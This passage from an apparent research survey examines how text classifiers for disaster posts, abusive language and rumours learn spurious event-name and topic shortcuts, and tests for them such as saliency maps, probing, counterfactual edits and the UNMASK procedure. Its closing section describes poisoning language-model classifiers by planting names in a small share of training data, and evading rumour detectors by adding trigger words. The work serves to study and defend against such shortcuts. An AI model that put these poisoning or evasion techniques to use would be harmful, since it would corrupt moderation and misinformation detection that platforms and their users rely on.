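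The label "related" causes a similar problem. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Domain Crisis Classification for Low-Resource Scenarios* (Sánchez, Sarmiento and colleagues, 2022) merged seven disaster collections and trained classifiers to recognize posts related to any crisis. One tweet reported the death toll of an earthquake in Japan, but researchers had collected it during an earthquake in Ecuador, so its original label was "not related". The merged dataset kept that label. The classifier correctly called the tweet crisis-related, but this counted as an error.

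The word "Ecuador" was a genuine cue in the original task, where the goal was to identify posts about that earthquake, but it is spurious in the merged task. Combining datasets can therefore change whether a classifier should use an event's name, even though the posts and their labels stay the same.

### New types of disaster

Sánchez and colleagues kept the events in the training and test data separate and compared training on the same type of disaster with training on other types. They trained random forests on text representations from several language models. The best F1 score for English posts about earthquakes was 0.84 after training on other earthquakes and 0.89 after training on floods and explosions. For floods, the best score was 0.90 after training on other floods and 0.87 after training on other types of disaster. Classifiers trained on earthquakes and floods reached 0.92 on an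 explosion in Texas. Classifiers trained on English posts about floods and explosions reached 0.86 on machine-translated Spanish posts about earthquakes.

Changing the type of disaster therefore lowered performance only slightly on this task, although the comparison is uneven. For English earthquakes, the classifiers had 35,720 training posts from other types and only 11,214 from the same type. The task is also broad, since words for death, rescue and prayer can identify a crisis of almost any type. Because every test used new events, the scores do not measure how much better the classifiers would have done on familiar ones.

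Sorting posts into detailed categories is harder. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Learning for Fine-Grained Disaster Tweet Classification* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned BERT on 20 labeled posts from each of seven HumAID categories. The model trained on earthquake posts had a macro F1 of 0.59 on other earthquake posts and 0.46 on flood posts. The model trained on wildfire posts scored 0.54 on wildfires and 0.46 on floods. The paper's own method, which also learns from unlabeled posts, dropped by similar amounts.

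All of these posts come from one dataset with one set of label definitions, so differing definitions can't explain the drop. The flood posts may simply be harder to classify, which can't be ruled out because no classifier in this comparison trained on floods.

BERT's accuracy rose from 64.1 percent on wildfires to 65.9 percent on floods, even though its macro F1 fell. This is probably because one category (rescue, volunteering and donations) accounts for 56 percent of the flood posts but only 27 percent of the wildfire posts.

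Since the type of disaster affects the results, relief agencies might do better with a separate classifier for each type. Jiang and Radenkovic (2026) tested this idea in *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts*, using CrisisBench, which combines eight disaster datasets. They trained one linear classifier on 70,099 posts about all types of disaster and another on the 17,586 of those posts about tropical cyclones. On cyclone posts, the cyclone classifier had a macro F1 of 0.546, compared with 0.528 for the general one.

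The specialist did slightly better with a quarter of the training data. But Jiang and Radenkovic point out that the same events appear in the training and test data. Both classifiers had trained on posts about the test cyclones, so the result doesn't show which would do better on a new one.

### Abuse classifiers on other datasets

Few abuse datasets identify events, so researchers usually test generalization by training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another. In experiments that Yin and Zubiaga reviewed in 2021, older neural networks typically lost about 30 points of macro F1 or more, and fine-tuned BERT models lost between 2 and 30.

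Some of the original scores were too high. According to the review, Arango and colleagues (2020) found that one leading model used features extracted from the training and test data together. They also found that, for another model, posts from the smaller class were duplicated before the data was split, so copies of the same post could appear in both the training and test sets. Part of the drop in these models' scores therefore came from correcting these errors.

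Definitions matter at least as much in abuse data as in disaster data. Yin and Zubiaga describe a comparison of average word representations in which "hate speech" in the Davidson dataset was very different from "hate speech", "racism" and "sexism" in the Waseem dataset. When a classifier is trained on one of these datasets and tested on the other, the task changes as well as the topics.

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko measured this effect by training BERT on the toxic and normal comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and testing it on several classes of tweets. The middle column of the table gives its accuracy for each class, and the last column gives its accuracy when they removed the normal comments on topics specific to Wikipedia, such as editing and copyright, from the training data.

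| Test tweets | All Wikipedia comments | Without normal comments on Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 94% | 96% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 62% | 67% |
| Sexist (Waseem) | 26% | 30% |
| Racist (Waseem) | 35% | 40% |
| Normal (Founta) | 96% | 97% |

The definition of "abusive" in the Founta dataset is close to Wikipedia's definition of "toxic", and the classifier transferred almost perfectly to abusive tweets despite the change of platform. It did much worse on the hateful, sexist and racist categories, which are defined more narrowly and whose tweets often contain no swear words. It missed three quarters of the sexist tweets, but its overall macro F1 on the tweets was still about 0.89, the same as on Wikipedia, because abusive and normal tweets make up most of the test set.

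Removing the Wikipedia topics improved results for every class. Changing only the balance between toxic and normal comments raised accuracy on one class and lowered it on the other, so improvement in every class is stronger evidence of a topic shortcut than a higher average would be. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko also trained a classifier on only the Wikipedia topics. It labeled many normal tweets toxic, apparently because it had learned to associate harmless comments with talk about editing.

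However, removing these topics gained only 1 to 5 points. Most sexist and racist tweets still went undetected, so the Wikipedia topics account for a small part of that failure. The rest more likely comes from the difference in definitions and the shortage of such abuse in the training data.

### Abuse classifiers on later posts

Tests on later posts from the same collection avoid most of the problems with definitions and are closer to how a moderation system works. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compared random and chronological splits on five datasets, with duplicates removed and the same share of abusive posts in the training and test sets. The table gives the macro F1 of RoBERTa for the English datasets and of BERT for the others.

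| Dataset | Period | Random split | Later posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem (English) | 33 months | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Founta (English) | 10 days | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Sexism on Weibo (Chinese) | 8 years | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Hate speech (Spanish) | 10 months | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Hate speech about immigrants, Roma and Muslims (Italian) | 26 months | 0.75 | 0.65 |

On Waseem, average recall fell much further than average precision, which suggests that the classifier missed much of the later abuse. The later tweets do not seem to have been inherently harder, since Jin and colleagues found that a prompted language model with no training on these datasets scored 0.71 on them, compared with 0.64 on the random test set. What RoBERTa had learned from the earlier tweets was less useful for the later ones.

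The spurious cues could include topics, such as the television show that many of the sexist tweets discuss. They could also include the habits of particular authors, because a handful of accounts wrote most of the abuse. If these accounts were active at different times, a chronological split separates authors as well as topics.

Jin and colleagues suggest that performance falls more when a dataset covers a longer period. The Chinese dataset is a clear exception, with almost no drop over eight years. They suggest one possible reason is that it contains only one type of abuse and so covers fewer topics. The way researchers collected the posts may matter too. For the Founta and Spanish datasets, they started with random samples and then selected likely abuse. For the Waseem and Italian datasets, they searched for terms about particular groups. But the two datasets that started with random samples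 also cover the shortest periods, so these five results can't separate the two explanations. The Founta dataset covers only ten days, during which the news may hardly have changed.

In an Italian experiment, Florio and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on each month from September 2018 to February 2019. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) reports that F1 fell over those six months by 0.23 for BERT and 0.28 for a support vector machine. Jin and colleagues add that training data from closer to the test period helped greatly, while more data alone did not. One would expect this if the topics of abuse change with the news.

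The study by Justen and colleagues came closest to deployed use. They obtained 256,173 reader comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, and the decisions of its professional moderators, who had rejected about 6.5 percent of them. They trained two sets of classifiers on equal numbers of comments, one set using comments from only the first year and the other using comments from the whole period, including the last eight months. They tested both sets on the same comments from those eight months, none of which appeared in either training set.

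The amount of training data and the test comments were the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of training on an earlier period. The classifiers trained on the first year did worse, and their performance dropped sharply when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Most of the new words in the test period were about the pandemic. By contrast, the news classifier that Verhoeven and colleagues tested had performed no worse on articles about the same event.

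The difference may lie partly in the models. Justen and colleagues used only the 3,000 most frequent words and phrases, without a pretrained language model that could relate a new word to familiar ones. Moderators may also have changed what they rejected during the pandemic, in which case even a classifier without shortcuts would have made more errors. Justen and colleagues also balanced the two classes, although 93.5 percent of the newspaper's comments were acceptable, so the scores do not measure how many false alarms the newspaper would have had.

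The share of abusive posts can also change over time. In the hate speech data in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024), hateful posts are less common in the earlier period than in the later one. A drop in performance on such data combines the effects of new topics and new class proportions. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the proportions.

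Most of this evidence comes from models of the BERT generation or earlier. *Hatevolution* (2025) notes the same about earlier work on changes in hate speech and extends the tests to 20 large language models.

### A classifier that lost little on new events

A simple Twitter classifier transferred fairly well to new types of event. Swamy, Ritter and de Marneffe (2017), in *i have a feeling trump will win*, trained it to decide whether a tweet's author was predicting that a named contender would win a contest. Their 3,543 labeled tweets covered ten categories of event, including the Oscars, tennis tournaments and elections. For each category, they compared a classifier trained on all ten with one trained on the other nine. This is a strict test, because withholding "Oscars" removes every year's ceremony from the training data.

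| Category | Test tweets | F1, trained on all | F1, category withheld | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian general election, 2014 | 44 | 60.3 | 39.0 | −21.3 |
| US presidential primaries, 2016 | 117 | 59.8 | 48.1 | −11.7 |
| Soccer World Cup | 56 | 76.0 | 67.5 | −8.5 |
| Ballon d'Or (soccer award) | 61 | 54.6 | 46.6 | −8.0 |
| Grand Slam tennis | 44 | 52.1 | 45.5 | −6.6 |
| Oscars | 64 | 69.5 | 63.8 | −5.7 |
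| Eurovision | 48 | 65.7 | 63.2 | −2.5 |
| US presidential election, 2016 | 54 | 52.0 | 52.3 | +0.3 |
| Rugby World Cup | 44 | 56.5 | 58.1 | +1.6 |
| Cricket World Cup | 49 | 61.9 | 66.8 | +4.9 |

The average fell by only about 6 points, from 60.8 to 55.1, and three categories improved slightly. The two large drops were for the Indian election and the American primaries. The American presidential election was unaffected, perhaps because the training data still included the primaries, which shared many of the same candidates and phrases.

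How the classifier represented names probably explains much of this result. Before training, Swamy and colleagues replaced the name of the contender in question with "TARGET" and the names of its rivals with "OPPONENT". The classifier could learn that "TARGET will win" predicts victory, whether the target is an actor or a rugby team, but not that tweets about Leonardo DiCaprio usually do. Elections were different because many of the tweets named a state as well as a candidate, and the classifier used the words between the two.

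The result also has weaknesses as evidence of robustness. With 44 test tweets, one tweet changes accuracy by more than 2 points, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The classifier was also not very good to begin with. When Swamy and colleagues removed the words around the names, it labeled almost every tweet a prediction of victory, yet its F1 for such predictions fell only from 68.8 to 63.8. If the scores for the withheld categories use the same measure, they could stay fairly high even if the classifier had learned little.

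### Why the drops differ between tasks

For the larger experiments, the next table shows what share of the classifiers' advantage over chance remained on new events or later posts. The disaster figure is based on the average score across the nine test disasters of Imran and colleagues, with chance assumed to be one sixth.

| Task and dataset | Familiar | New | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumor class, Twitter15 | 89% | 43% | 28% |
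| Abuse, Waseem | 0.83 | 0.66 | 49% |
| Type of disaster information | 0.84 | 0.54 | 56% |
| Rumor or not, PHEME | 0.85 | 0.71 | 59% |
| Hate speech, Italian | 0.75 | 0.65 | 61% |
| Sexism, Chinese | 0.78 | 0.77 | 97% |
| Hate speech, Spanish | 0.73 | 0.73 | 97% |
| Abuse, Founta | 0.88 | 0.88 | 99% |

The rows differ in measure, model and kind of split, so small differences between them mean little. But the failure clearly extends beyond rumors, and it is usually less severe when people can tell the label by reading the post. Disaster classifiers and the abuse classifiers with the largest drops kept at least about half their advantage, while the best detector on Twitter15 kept little more than a quarter.

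Two differences between the tasks could explain this pattern. In Twitter15, the event almost determines a post's label, but posts about a single earthquake include damage reports, donations and prayers, so the earthquake's name is a weaker guide to the label. The disaster posts also contain better genuine cues, which remain useful when the event names change. Results on PHEME suggest that both differences matter, since classifiers kept far more of their advantage when detecting rumors than when judging whether rumors were true.

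Abuse datasets vary for a similar reason. Insults are genuine cues that remain useful when the news changes, but datasets built from searches about particular groups or controversies also contain topic words linked to the label. The Chinese dataset shows that a keyword search does not always lead to a large drop in performance. Its creators searched for general terms such as "feminism" and then collected the comments under the posts they found, so the comments need not contain the search terms.

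Disaster classifiers also lose accuracy when they have not learned genuine cues for a new event. For example, a word-counting classifier trained on English posts about floods cannot recognize damage reports in Italian. Removing every event name from its training data would not supply the missing cues.

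## Tests of what a trained classifier relies on

Researchers have to examine a trained classifier to find out which words it relies on, because tests on new events cannot show this. They can inspect its calculations as it processes a post, or alter the post or the training data and see how the predictions change.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a kind of attribution that scores each word in a text by its effect on a prediction. A neural classifier represents every word as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and calculates an output score f from all the vectors. Gradient saliency measures how fast f changes when one word's vector changes slightly:

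saliency of word i = ‖∂f / ∂xᵢ‖

Here xᵢ is the vector of word i, and the bars mean the overall size of the derivatives.

In *Event-Related Bias Removal for Real-time Disaster Events*, Spiliopoulou, Medina Maza and colleagues (2020) made saliency maps for classifiers that decide whether a disaster tweet is critical, meaning that emergency officers should see it quickly. They compared a plain LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads words in order, with a version trained to discard information about the event. In two of their example tweets, the plain model put the most weight on the location, while the second model put more weight on phrases such as "mandatory evacuations" and "broken pipeline". In a third tweet, the plain model weighted the words almost evenly, while the second model concentrated on the casualties.

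The maps are consistent with the idea that ordinary training makes a classifier rely on place names. But they cover only a few tweets, which Spiliopoulou and colleagues chose because they contained names or important information such as casualties. A place name can also be a genuine cue for this task, because officers can act more easily on a message that names a place. The plain model may have learned that naming any place makes a message more likely to be critical, rather than linking one town to the "critical" label.

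The classifiers' mistakes provide some further evidence. On tweets about a 2012 flood in the Philippines, the plain model labeled some unimportant messages critical, and most of these contained place names or other names. One was a joke that a flooded expressway near Manila was now a river. This sample also favors the conclusion, because it includes only tweets that the plain model got wrong and the other model got right.

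### How far to trust a saliency map

Different attribution methods can give the same word opposite importance rankings. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes a BERT sentiment classifier applied to a movie review containing the word "eastwood". Gradient saliency ranked the word as the most important in the sentence, two other methods ranked it as the least important, and a fourth ranked it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

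To measure which attribution methods work, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts by adding made-up words to some training texts and setting the labels according to those words. They tested classifiers on texts whose labels depended only on the planted words. Classifiers trained on the altered data were at least 99.7 percent accurate, while those trained on the original data were 50 percent accurate, no better than guessing. The first group must therefore have used the planted words, so a good attribution method should rank those words at the top.

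For BERT, gradient saliency ranked the planted word first in 99 percent of texts when the shortcut was a single word. When the shortcut was a pair of words, the method's top two included 87 to 100 percent of the planted words, depending on the dataset. For an LSTM, the method found single words reliably in movie reviews but in at most 37 percent of comments from a toxicity dataset, and it found only about half of the words in a pair. The maps of disaster tweets may have missed important words, since they came from an LSTM and many event names have more than one word.

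One reason for such failures is that a gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose an event word has a weight of 5 in a logistic regression and no other word matters. The classifier gives the associated label a probability of 99.3 percent. The probability curve is almost flat there, so its derivative with respect to the word is only about 0.03, yet deleting the word would lower the probability to 50 percent. In this simple model, the flattening shrinks the gradients for all words by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same, but in a deep network it may affect some words more than others.

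Attribution methods can agree with one another and still misjudge what a classifier relies on. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested a sentiment classifier built on GPT-2 Small, comparing attribution scores for features inside the network, not individual words, with the effects of direct interventions. The methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but agreed poorly with the measured effects. In pairs of texts that differed only in a planted sentiment cue, attribution recovered inserted cues fairly well (0.79, where chance is 0.5) but deleted cues barely better than chance (0.52).

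*Feature salience* (2026) argues that the attribution scores in saliency maps follow how prominent a feature is, not how informative it is about the task. If a map highlights "Manila", a researcher still needs separate evidence that the training data linked the word to a label and that the classifier learned the link. Saliency maps are therefore a good way to find possible shortcuts, especially for BERT, but they cannot establish that a name is a shortcut.

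### Probing for the event

Probing examines a classifier's internal representations instead of its output. A researcher passes posts through the trained classifier, records the vector it calculates for each one, and trains a small second classifier to predict a property of the posts from those vectors. If the second classifier can predict which event a post is about, the vectors contain information about the event.

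Seeberger and colleagues probed three models trained on disaster posts from HumAID and CrisisLex. One was an ordinary BERT classifier. Another received only the event-related parts of each post, such as names, hashtags and numbers. The third was the main component of their own system, trained to rely less on those parts. They trained logistic regressions to predict the event, the type of disaster and the type of information from each model's vectors for 5 percent of the training posts, about 2,000 from HumAID and 630 from CrisisLex. They repeated this 25 times with different random samples.

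The vectors from the model that saw only event-related words were good for identifying the event and the type of disaster, but much worse for identifying the type of information. This confirms that names, hashtags and numbers largely give away the event. The main part of Seeberger and colleagues' system showed the opposite pattern for events and information types. The ordinary BERT classifier had the best information-type scores on the training events but did worse than their system on new ones. They see this as support for their hypothesis that ordinary training gives more weight to the features of familiar events.

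That explanation is plausible, but the probes cannot confirm it, because a classifier may encode information that does not affect its predictions. Suppose its vector for a post has two numbers, e for the event and c for signs of damage, and its output is 0 × e + 3 × c. A probe would recover the event perfectly from e, but changing e would not change the output. A language model such as BERT probably distinguishes "Kaikoura" from "Mexico" even before it is fine-tuned on disaster labels. Probing the same model before fine-tuning would show how much of the event information it already encoded.

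People wrote many more warnings after the Kaikoura earthquake than after the one in Mexico, so a probe could partly guess the event from genuine signs of advice. Even a classifier with no access to names would therefore carry some information about the event, and a high probe score would not prove that it relies on names. A low score would also be inconclusive, because logistic regression can miss information that the vectors store in a more complicated form.

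### Reversing a link between training and testing

To find out whether a classifier uses a cue, researchers have to change the cue and observe the effect. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this by choosing which texts went into the training and test sets. They used 16 collections of true and false texts, including PHEME, Twitter15 and Twitter16. They used an automatic classifier to assign each text to one of eight topics, then combined the topics into two groups. One group contained sports, entertainment, business and health, and the other lifestyle, technology, politics and crime.

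In training, every text from the first group was real and every text from the second was fake. The test set reversed this pairing. A detector that followed only the topic would be 100 percent accurate in training and 0 percent accurate in the test. For comparison, Wan and colleagues trained the same detector on a random sample of the same size.

The table shows some results for a detector built on DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. The last two datasets come from Tianchi, a data-science competition platform, and StreamingQA, a set of questions and answers that Wan and colleagues turned into true and false statements.

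| Dataset | Test texts | Random training sample | Topic link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME | 64 | 79.7% | 64.1% |
| Twitter15 | 23 | 73.9% | 47.8% |
| Twitter16 | 19 | 78.9% | 52.6% |
| AntiVax (vaccine tweets) | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| Celebrity (entertainment news) | 19 | 63.2% | 78.9% |
| Tianchi | 57 | 80.7% | 35.1% |
| Streaming-Misinfo | 45 | 48.9% | 71.1% |

Accuracy fell on 12 of the 16 datasets, stayed the same on two and rose on two. The test sets are so small that the fall on Twitter15 amounts to 11 posts classified correctly instead of 17, and the rise on Celebrity comes from three articles. Wan and colleagues also report the best of five runs, which makes small differences less reliable. Across all 639 test texts, which give a steadier figure, accuracy fell from 82 to 73 percent.

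The Tianchi result is the clearest evidence that the detector used topic, because 35.1 percent is well below what guessing between two labels would give. On Twitter15, part of the fall could come from unfamiliar events rather than from the reversed topic. Posts about one event usually share a topic, and in Twitter15 they nearly always share a label too, so selecting posts by topic and label tends to put all the posts about an event in either the training set or the test set. The random sample doesn't separate events this way.

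Wan and colleagues tested a worst case by making topic predict truth perfectly in training and then reversing the link completely, whereas most names from old events don't appear in posts about new ones. In the earlier two-event example, accuracy was 75 percent on a new event but 10 percent when the names returned with the opposite association. The results also come from a detector trained on data where topic predicts truth perfectly, so they don't measure how much a detector trained on the unaltered dataset relies on topic.

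A topic is also much broader than an event keyword. Politics includes thousands of events, and a detector could recognize it from words such as "election" and "senator" without relying on the name of any one story. Wan and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only a small network on top of it. Fine-tuning the whole model might produce stronger or weaker shortcuts.

### Cues added by rewriting

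To control the cue more closely, Wan and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the texts to sound positive or negative, formal or informal, or simple or complex, while keeping the claims the same. They paired one style with real texts and the other with fake texts in training, and reversed the pairing for testing. In another version, the styles were three general ways of rewriting a text, such as paraphrasing it or turning it into a news item. The table gives average accuracy on the 16 datasets.

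| Cue linked to the label | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 78.1% | 80.2% |
| General way of rewriting | 17.3% | 11.2% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1% | 19.2% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Author's supposed age | 73.4% | 74.6% |
| Author's supposed gender | 74.3% | 74.0% |

The detectors' accuracy of 17.3 percent was well below the roughly 50 percent expected from random guessing. They were consistently wrong because they relied on style. When Wan and colleagues trained DeBERTa with sentiment as the cue, it also improved at distinguishing positive from negative texts in separate sentiment datasets, by up to 26.7 points.

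The last two rows are a check on the method. The language model was instructed to write as a young or old person, or as a man or a woman, but three human experts could hardly tell the resulting texts apart. With almost no cue to learn, the detectors lost only a few points. Rewriting by itself also did little harm when the style was unrelated to the label, so the large losses came from the link between style and label.

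These tests are as extreme as the topic test, because the training data contained no exceptions. When Wan and colleagues added texts with the test's pairing to the AntiVax training data, accuracy rose sharply. Real event datasets with post-level labels contain many such exceptions, but event-level labeling removes them.

### Planting and swapping a name

Names resemble event keywords more than topics or writing styles do. In the experiment described earlier, Grunenwald and colleagues planted actors' names as shortcuts in movie reviews. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a similar setup to determine how few examples a classifier needs to learn such a shortcut. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 24,862 short reviews, placing one actor's name in some positive reviews and another's in some negative ones. To test the model, they inserted each name into both positive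 and negative reviews.

When about 0.3 percent of the training reviews contained a planted name, the classifier was 77 percent accurate on reviews with their original names. Swapping in the name linked to the wrong label lowered accuracy to 44 percent. When 1 percent of the training reviews contained a planted name, the classifier misclassified every review with a name linked to the wrong label. Even with a planted name in only 0.1 percent of the training reviews, a fifth of which had the opposite label, a name linked to the wrong label lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

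By comparison, the 78 posts with Paul Walker's name make up about 5 percent of Twitter15, and all of them have the same label. The two results show that a name doesn't have to be common to become a shortcut, though they don't transfer exactly to Twitter15, which has shorter texts, more classes and whole headlines that repeat.

Eshuijs and colleagues then changed the calculation inside the classifier, which can show whether it uses the information it holds. They ran the same review twice, once with a planted name and once with a neutral name of the same length. They copied the output of selected parts of the network from one run into the other and measured how much the prediction changed. Most of the change came from a few attention heads, the components that move information between words, in the last layers. These heads picked up information from the planted name and pushed the prediction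 toward the label linked to that name.

Copying this chain of activity into a review with a neutral name reproduced 57 percent of the planted name's effect on positive reviews and 69 percent on negative ones. Switching off the attention heads reduced the accuracy loss caused by contradictory names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than 1 point. A probe could have found the name in the network, but could not have shown that it caused the errors. However, Eshuijs and colleagues knew which name to look for because they had planted it.

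### From a suspicious pattern to a tested shortcut

Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK, a procedure with four main steps, to find suspicious patterns without knowing them in advance and then test whether a classifier uses them. They applied it mainly to MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

1. **Propose candidate cues.** A language model examines batches of training texts without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For MNLI it suggested 625 patterns, and removing duplicates and faulty code reduced them to 172.
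2. **Test the link with the label.** The program splits the data into two parts and applies Fisher's exact test to each pattern in one part. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce such a strong link, given how common the pattern and the label are. Because the program tests many patterns, it also corrects for the number of tests. A pattern must then pass again in the other part, and the program keeps the ten highest-scoring patterns.
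3. **Remove the cue from real texts.** For each pattern, a language model makes a counterfactual edit that removes the pattern but should leave the correct label unchanged. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label.
4. **Measure the change in the prediction.** The program compares the classifier's output before and after each edit.

The measure in the last step is

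Δp = p(linked label | edited text) − p(linked label | original text)

If the classifier uses the cue, Δp should be negative. UNMASK counts a cue as used if the average fall is statistically significant and exceeds a threshold, which was 3 percentage points for MNLI.

Before making the edits, UNMASK runs a screening test that takes less work. It selects training texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label, and checks whether the classifier chooses the linked label more often for these texts than for texts without the cue. UNMASK drops any pattern that fails. All ten MNLI patterns passed, but the edits showed that BERT used nine of them and the related model RoBERTa used only six. The table gives examples, with an odds ratio that compares the odds of the label with and without the cue.

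| Cue | Linked label | Odds ratio | Average Δp | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.5 | −15.0 points | Used | Used |
| The second contains a negation | Contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 | Used | Used |
| The second is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | −11.1 | Used | Used |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.4 | −6.8 | Used | Not used |
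| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradicts | 3.4 | −6.7 | Used | Not used |
| Both contain words such as "all" or "never", but only one has a negative word of this kind | Contradicts | 8.1 | −10.1 | Used | Not used |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

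BERT used three cues that RoBERTa did not, although both models were trained on the same labeled pairs. The strength of the link between a cue and a label therefore cannot predict whether a particular classifier will use the cue. The results were the same in all three training runs of each model, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the difference.

The last row shows the strong link mentioned earlier that had no detectable influence on either classifier. But its average shift of 7.4 points is larger than the shifts for two cues that BERT did use. The pattern occurs in only 1 percent of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to detect a real effect. Rare event names will also sometimes be marked "not confirmed" because too few posts contain them.

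In movie reviews, words such as "awesome" and "stupid" were strongly linked to the label, but UNMASK found that BERT used none of the patterns the method could test. A sentiment classifier presumably does respond to such words, but an edit that keeps a review positive has to keep its praise or replace it with other praise, so the prediction barely changes. The edits therefore test whether the classifier depends on particular words beyond the meaning they share with other words.

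When classifying online comments as toxic or not, both models used all ten patterns that UNMASK selected. Removing religious keywords lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. Insults are a good reason to call a comment toxic and religious words are a poor one, but UNMASK shows only that a classifier uses a cue. A person who knows the task still has to decide whether the cue is spurious.

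In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. Edits can also change other features of the text, such as its length or tone. When several cues occur together, UNMASK usually removes them all, so the shift may exaggerate the effect of each. Because every cue has to be a line of code, the method can't find patterns such as a writing style or a topic that people discuss in many different words.

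### An illustration with an event keyword

Ravuru and Srivastava did not test event keywords, but the same steps would work on one. Take the word "Kaikoura" and the label "caution and advice" in HumAID. Suppose each place name appears in every post about its earthquake and nowhere else. The counts for the 2016 Kaikoura earthquake and the 2017 earthquake in Mexico are then:

| | Caution and advice | Other labels |
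|---|---|---|
| Posts with "Kaikoura" | 493 | 1,724 |
| Posts with "Mexico" | 35 | 2,001 |

The odds ratio is (493 × 2,001) / (1,724 × 35), or about 16, and Fisher's test would easily rule out chance. The link would also pass the second test on the other part of the data. But a random split puts posts about the same earthquake in both parts, so the second test only confirms that the link exists in this dataset, not that posts about the next earthquake near Kaikoura would contain as much advice.

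The screening test would use the 1,724 Kaikoura posts with labels other than advice. If the classifier wrongly labeled 10 percent of them as advice, compared with 2 percent of the 2,001 Mexico posts with labels other than advice, it might be relying on the name "Kaikoura". The difference could also come from some other feature of the Kaikoura posts, such as frequent mentions of the coast.

The next step is to replace only the name in each post. "The bridge in Kaikoura has collapsed" might become "The bridge in Oakridge has collapsed", which still reports damage but names a town that doesn't appear in the training data. Suppose that across 200 such pairs the average probability of the advice label falls from 25 to 10 percent, so Δp is −15 points. If the individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the t-statistic is −15 / (20 / √200), or about −10.6. That is far beyond what chance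 would explain, so the classifier would be using the name.

A small shift in the prediction would be harder to interpret, because the post might also contain "New Zealand" or a local hashtag, and the classifier could recognize the earthquake from those. A careful test would therefore replace each event word separately and then all of them together. It would also swap one unfamiliar town's name for another's, to measure how much the prediction changes when any name changes.

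Replacing a name in a post may change the post's correct truth label. Labeling by event also means that all 78 posts that name Paul Walker are labeled "true", so the screening test has no posts with his name and a different label. Researchers would have to skip that step or write their own examples.

### Edits to rumor posts

Ni and colleagues edited posts with event words. They began with attention weights, which indicate how much of each word's information a network passes on. They looked for words that received at least 80 percent of the weight in a post and appeared in at least 5 percent of posts. Only "Obama" and "Paul" qualified in Twitter15, and only "Obama" and "Sydney" in Twitter16. More than 90 percent of the posts with "Obama" are labeled false, while "Paul" and "Sydney" are linked to true posts because of Paul Walker's death and a hostage crisis in a Sydney café.

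They then rewrote the test posts that contained these words to mean the opposite, keeping the names in place, and reversed the labels. For example, they changed the opening of a false post from "Obama says" to "Obama does not say" and labeled the post true. The table gives BERT's accuracy on the whole test set, including the unedited posts.

| Test set | Twitter15 | Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.7% | 91.1% |
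| "Obama" posts reversed | 84.8% | 81.5% |
| "Paul" or "Sydney" posts reversed as well | 73.1% | 68.6% |

The total fall on Twitter15 is 16.6 points. Together, "Obama" and "Paul" appear in about 16.6 percent of the posts in that dataset. If they are as common in the test set as in the full dataset, BERT's prediction must have stayed the same for nearly every edited post.

This is strong evidence that BERT ignored the change in meaning, but not that the names alone were responsible. Each edited post kept most of its headline, and BERT could have recognized the story from those other words. A classifier that handles "not" badly would also make the same mistakes. UNMASK's edits separate these explanations better because they remove the suspected cue and keep the label.

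Ni and colleagues also tried putting names into unrelated statements. Their classifier labeled "Human blood is generally blue" false, but labeled it true when they added "in Sydney" at the end. It also labeled a statement that some people can live forever false, but labeled it true when "Paul Walker" replaced "Some people". These edits leave the statements false and isolate the effect of the names much better. However, they are individual examples, and there was no comparison, such as adding "in Madrid", to rule out that any place name would change the answer.

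### What an adversary could gain

If a detector treats a word as a sign of truth, someone spreading a false story can add the word without changing the story. For example, they could end a post about a fake cure with "in Sydney" or with a hashtag, which doesn't have to fit the sentence. This takes almost no effort and might let the post escape review. An adversary could also add "Obama" to copies of a true report so that the detector flags them as false.

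The adversary needs to know which words the detector relies on. Twitter15 and Twitter16 are public, so anyone can count the links between words and labels in them, though not every detector will use every link. Someone who can submit posts and see the results could also test words one by one. Wan and colleagues' experiments suggest that the attack fails against a detector that has not learned the link, because rewriting had only a small effect when there was no link.

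Someone who can influence the training data could first create the link between a cue and a label. In the movie-review experiment, Eshuijs and colleagues found that planting names in about 75 of nearly 25,000 training reviews was enough to lower accuracy by 33 percentage points on reviews where the name contradicted the label. Researchers who collect posts by keyword could pick up a similar number from a few coordinated accounts, although the posts would also have to receive the label the accounts wanted.

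## Training experiments that suppress event information

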